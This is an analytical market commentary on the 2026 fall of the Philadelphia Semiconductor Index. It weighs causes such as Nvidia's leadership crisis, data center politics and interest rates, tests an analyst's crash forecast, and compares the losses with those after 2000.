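On 4 August the SOX rose more than 7% and the S&P 500 closed at a record, according to 第一财经's *美股收盘：道指、标普500指数均再创新高 光通信、存储板块集体上涨* (2026). Intel and SanDisk gained more than 10%. The SOX rose 2.3% on 27 August after Nvidia's results beat expectations, 聯合新聞網 reported.

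Nvidia's shares reached a record high on 6 October, but the SOX never returned to its June peak. It fell for seven sessions in a row that month, losing more than 12%, and was heading for an eighth loss on the Friday. Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks’ On Track For 8-Day Slide Erasing $2 Trillion* called this the index's fifth correction of 2026. The article cited worries about AI spending, higher interest rates and competition in memory chips. Dave Maza, who runs the fund company Roundhill Investments, pointed to Chinese memory makers in particular but said supply was sold out through 2027.

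The index was still up nearly 60% for the year at that point, which implies a high of about 13,000 before the slide. On 29 October it closed at 11,518.20, almost exactly its level on 6 May.

### The fall of 5 November

The SOX lost about 11% over the next four trading days, as Intel's shares fell by about a third on a weak forecast. The index fell another 12.25% on Thursday 5 November, its worst day since March 2020. Qualcomm and Arm had both disappointed investors with their reports after Wednesday's close. According to NDTV Profit's *Chips In Free Fall*, Qualcomm's forecast for phone chips was below expectations.

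Those two companies were too small a part of the index to account for the fall. AMD lost 17.3% that day and Micron 17.5%, far more than Qualcomm's 9.5%. Investors were also reacting to the midterm elections two days earlier, when Democrats won in several states where many voters opposed new data centers. Strategists at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could disrupt around 30% of the data center capacity expected for 2028. Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp thought that politicians were unlikely to stop construction altogether but that any slowdown would be a concern, according to Financial Express' *Chip stocks get hammered*.

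The election doesn't fully explain the timing, because US shares had rallied on Wednesday, when investors already knew the election result. They may have needed a day to consider what it meant for data centers, or the chip companies' results may have mattered more. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) also cited rising interest rates and fears that AI companies were adding debt faster than revenue.

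By the close, 28 of the 30 largest holdings in the SOXX fund were at least 20% below their record closes, and half had lost more than 50%, according to Cingari. On Friday the losses spread to Asia, where the KOSPI fell more than 6% and Japan's Nikkei 225 fell 5.9%.

### Nvidia's leadership crisis

Chip shares recovered part of the loss over the next week, helped by strong results from CoreWeave.

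Investors at first treated the resignation as a problem for Nvidia alone. Early that day Nvidia was down 7.6% while AMD was up 4.3% and Broadcom 5.5%, and the SOX had lost only 1.3%, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks*. The next day AMD fell by as much as 10% and Broadcom 7%, although neither had become a weaker competitor. Investors who had expected Nvidia's rivals to gain now seemed to think the whole industry would suffer.

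Nvidia finances some of the data center companies that buy its chips. A weaker Nvidia might provide less financing, and those companies would then order less from other chipmakers too. Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) reported that this circular financing was adding to investors' concerns.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Angelo Kourkafas of the brokerage Edward Jones wondered whether investors would sell other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, according to *Wall St slides as Nvidia overhang weighs on tech* (2026). Jim Cramer had raised the same worry in the spring. The sale came in the week of the worst losses, but so did a lot of other bad news, and the sale's effect on chip shares is unknown.

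#### 20 November

The SOX fell 17% in the week to 20 November, including 10.73% on the Friday. According to *Chipwerte*, an article on the German site aktiencheck, Nvidia lost almost 14% that day after a report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining its bookkeeping.

The same article mentions that three of Nvidia's customers, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, reported negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Their capital expenditure exceeded the cash their businesses brought in, so they had to use savings or borrow to cover the difference. That weakened the earlier argument that such companies could pay for much of the AI build-out themselves, but none of the three had cut its AI investment.

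Interest rates were rising too. Consumer prices had risen faster than expected in October, and traders thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would almost certainly raise its rate in December. The yield on 10-year US government bonds had risen from 4.36% on 6 May to about 4.9%, and by 1 December it had passed 5%. An increase from 4.36% to 5% lowers the present value of a profit ten years away by about 6%. The SOX fell much more than that, so higher rates can directly explain only a small part of its loss. They could have contributed more indirectly, by making it harder for data center companies to borrow.

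#### The 14% rebound

On Monday 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang after pressure from President Trump. The SOX rose 14.03%, its largest one-day gain since April 2025. Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 36.6%, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Shares Surge 36.6% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO* (2026). If Nvidia made up a tenth of the SOX, a 34% gain in its shares would account for 3.4 of the 14 percentage points. Micron and Intel also rose by more than 10%, while AMD and Broadcom, the two rivals that had gained most from Huang's exit, rose about 6% and less than 3% in morning trading.

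The rebound supports the view that the leadership crisis had caused much of that week's loss. But the index recovered only about two-thirds of that loss on Monday, and it gave up most of that gain over the next two sessions. Matt Maley, chief market strategist at Miller Tabak, pointed out that delays in data center construction and customers' resistance to AI companies' prices were still unresolved, according to Asianet Newsable's *SOXX Heads For Biggest Single-Day Gain in Over 18 Months*.

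Trade policy added to the uncertainty. A US proposal would put tariffs on 14 trading partners, with rates of up to 40% for China. Lawmakers of both parties responded to Huang's return by calling for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips, and the US introduced new export controls. On 25 November the SOX fell as low as 8,129 during trading. S&P Global Ratings warned that day that it might downgrade Nvidia's credit rating because of concerns about the company's governance. AskTraders noted that the warning came after the index had recovered from its low, so it could not have caused the morning's fall.

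#### The first week of December

The index gained 4.7% on 1 December, when Huang testified in Congress, and closed just above 10,000 two days later. On Friday 4 December it fell 6.4% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its monthly sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November. According to CNBC's summary in Ehsan's article, that was almost 20% below the company's internal target and roughly the same as two months earlier. Nvidia also said it would file its quarterly report late.

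The index had lost 3.6% on 28 April after a similar *Wall Street Journal* report about OpenAI's targets. The December news was worse because OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months, whereas in April the company had been growing, but more slowly than planned.

### Krinsky's forecast on four tests

Krinsky's forecast of a 25% to 30% fall came true when measured from the 6 May close. The SOX closed 26.7% below that level on 20 November. It closed well above the forecast range on the next trading day and did not close inside it again through 4 December, although it traded as low as 29% below the 6 May close on 25 November.

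By 20 November the index had fallen 42.5% from its June record, more than Krinsky had expected. It had already been 29% below the record at its July low, so if his forecast meant a fall from the next peak, it came true within weeks and was greatly exceeded in November. The fall was still only half as deep as the 84% loss after 2000, which he had said he did not expect to see again.

A fall of 42.5% also exceeds the 40% threshold that Greenwood and colleagues use to define a crash. But whether the decline meets that definition depends on which prices one compares, because the SOX fell only 34% from the end of June to the end of November.

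Krinsky's timing was poor. He suggested that 6 May itself might be a peak, but a one-day gain of 5.5% on Friday 8 May took the index to a new record, according to 聯合新聞網's *五大利多添柴火！費半今又狂漲5.5%再創新高 漲勢遠勝美股大盤*. The index took 198 days to reach his range and rose 28% first. That delay could have determined whether an investor who bet on a fall with put options made money. An option to sell at the 6 May level would have expired worthless on 29 October, while one that expired a week later would have paid out 21.5% of that level.

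The long wait also makes the forecast easier to fulfill by chance, so one success is weak evidence of an analyst's skill. If the index had no tendency to rise or fall and its daily moves had a standard deviation of 3%, it would have had about a 40% chance of closing at least 25% below its starting level at some point in the 138 trading days from 6 May to 20 November. With a standard deviation of 2%, the chance would have been about 20%.

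Krinsky's stated reasons differed from the reported causes. He pointed to the extreme rise in chip shares and to good news that might already be reflected in their prices. Nobody in May could have known about Huang's resignation or the SEC report, and the articles on Krinsky's note do not mention interest rates, data center politics or the finances of cloud companies.

Krinsky was right, though, that chip shares could fall a long way while the companies' results stayed strong. Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in the year to the October quarter, and the company forecast a further increase to about $130 billion for the next quarter. Yet on 12 November its shares traded at about 12 times expected earnings, their lowest ratio since November 2012. Investors would now pay much less for each dollar of expected profit, a change that a technical analyst can anticipate without predicting any particular news.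 But they may also have thought the profit forecasts were too high, which would be a doubt about the fundamentals he had called "clearly better" than in 2000.

Scherer's analysis partly supports him in hindsight. It treats the whole period since May as the formation of a market top and, after the index broke below its July low, warns of a further fall of at least 3,000 points. A 3,000-point fall from that low would take the index to about 7,445, 35% below its 6 May level. The index had not come close to that by 4 December. A top that takes several months to form can be identified on a chart only after prices have fallen below its range, so nobody deciding whether to sell in May could have used this analysis.

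### Selling on 6 May compared with holding

The table compares two people who each had $10,000 in a fund tracking the SOX at the close on 6 May. One sold and kept the cash, and the other held. The figures exclude dividends, interest, taxes and trading costs.

| | Sold on 6 May | Held |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | $10,000 | $12,756 |
| 29 October | $10,000 | $10,040 |
| 20 November | $10,000 | $7,329 |
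| 4 December | $10,000 | $8,161 |

By December, the seller was $1,839 ahead, and interest at 4% a year would have added about $230. But for most of the first six months the seller had gained little by selling, and in June was more than $2,700 behind.

The seller's result also depended on when they bought back. Someone who waited for a 25% fall and bought at 8,605 would have had about $10,880 on 4 December, a third more than the holder. Someone who waited for a 30% fall would still have been in cash, because the index never closed that low. Someone who lost patience and bought back at the June record would have had about $6,400, much less than the holder, even though the fall they were warned about eventually came.

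A person who bought at the March low and sold on 6 May would have gained 61%. Holding until 4 December would have left a gain of 31%, down from 105% at the June peak.

Investors who held leveraged chip funds did far worse than those who held unleveraged ones. The leveraged fund SOXL lost 38.7% on 5 November alone, leaving it 86% below its June high, according to Richter (2026) in *Bloodletting in Semiconductor Stocks*. During the rebound on 23 November, it was still down about 9% for the year, while the unleveraged SOXX fund was up nearly 34%.

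### AMD, Intel, Arm, Qualcomm and Nvidia

The five companies' shares peaked at different times. On 22 June, the day of the SOX's record close, Intel traded at about $141 and Arm at $417, according to headlines from 鉅亨網. Those prices were 25% and 76% above their 6 May closes. Qualcomm traded at $207 on 25 June, up 8% from its 6 May close. AMD and Nvidia peaked in October.

| | Close on 6 May | Later price | Change | Below record close on 5 November |
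|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $113.01 | $51.28 (20 November) | −55% | 63% |
| Nvidia | $207.66 | $125.53 (20 November) | −40% | 24% |
| Arm | $237.30 | roughly $170 (5 November) | about −30% | 62% |
| Qualcomm | $192.57 | $168.66 (25 November) | −12% | 38% |
| AMD | $421.47 | about $404 (5 November) | −4% | 38% |

The later prices are from different days, so the table is not a strict ranking. Intel's price is calculated from its percentage gain on 23 November, and AMD's and Arm's prices are calculated from their percentage losses. Arm's is the least certain because it relies on the assumption that the shares' record close was near their mid-June level.

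AMD's October record works out at about $649, or 54% above its close on 6 May, the day after its May results. Buyers that day paid what looked like a very high price, but they had five months to sell at a large profit. By the close on 5 November, that profit had disappeared. AMD's shares fell a further 8% on 4 December, more than the SOX did.

Investors who bought chip shares in May because they believed AI spending was expanding beyond Nvidia lost the most on Intel. Richter noted that Intel's shares had risen 230% in less than three months, to $142 on 12 June, and then lost most of that gain. In early November they were back to around $52, a price they had first reached in early 2000.

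Nvidia held up best of the five until November and then fell fastest, from $181.60 on 5 November to $125.53 two weeks later. On 1 December it was still 34% below its record close, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／三大指數收紅 費半大漲4.7% 黃仁勳聽證輝達反彈領AI股續漲* (2026), which puts it at about $158. That was 24% below its price on 6 May.

### The wider market compared with 2000

Other shares fell much less than chip shares. On 20 November the S&P 500 closed at 6,910.39, 6.2% below its 6 May level, and the Nasdaq Composite was down 12.5%. Chip companies had made up 18% of the S&P 500 in May. If they fell as much as the SOX, they accounted for about 4.8 percentage points of the index's fall, and the other shares together fell by less than 2%.

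The table compares the losses in 2026 with those from the 2000 peaks to the 2002 lows. The 2026 losses for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq are measured from the close on 27 August. They would be somewhat larger if either index rose higher after that date.

| | To 20 November 2026 | 2000 to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | −42.5% | −84% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −14.8% | −78% |
| S&P 500 | −10.6% | −49% |

The SOX lost four times as much as the S&P 500 in 2026, but less than twice as much after 2000. The earlier fall also destroyed many internet and telephone companies and overlapped with a recession. In 2026 most large companies were still reporting good profits. Of the 450 S&P 500 companies that had published third-quarter results by 12 November, 83.6% had beaten expectations.

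The comparison is uneven because it sets five months against more than two years. On 1 September 2000, about five months after its March record, the S&P 500 closed within 1% of that record, and most of its losses came later. But the Nasdaq had fallen 37% by 23 May 2000, ten weeks after its peak, so technology shares as a whole did much worse at that stage than in 2026.

Shares were also cheaper in 2026 than in 2000. By 1 December the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023. That left less room for a fall like the one after 2000, if companies earned what analysts expected. But much of the expected earnings growth came from AI spending, so a sharp cut in that spending would mean that the forecasts were too high and the ratio was too low. The chip industry's earnings forecasts proved too high in the same way in 2001.

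On 4 December the S&P 500 closed at about 7,290, only 1% lower than on 6 May, while the SOX was 18% lower.
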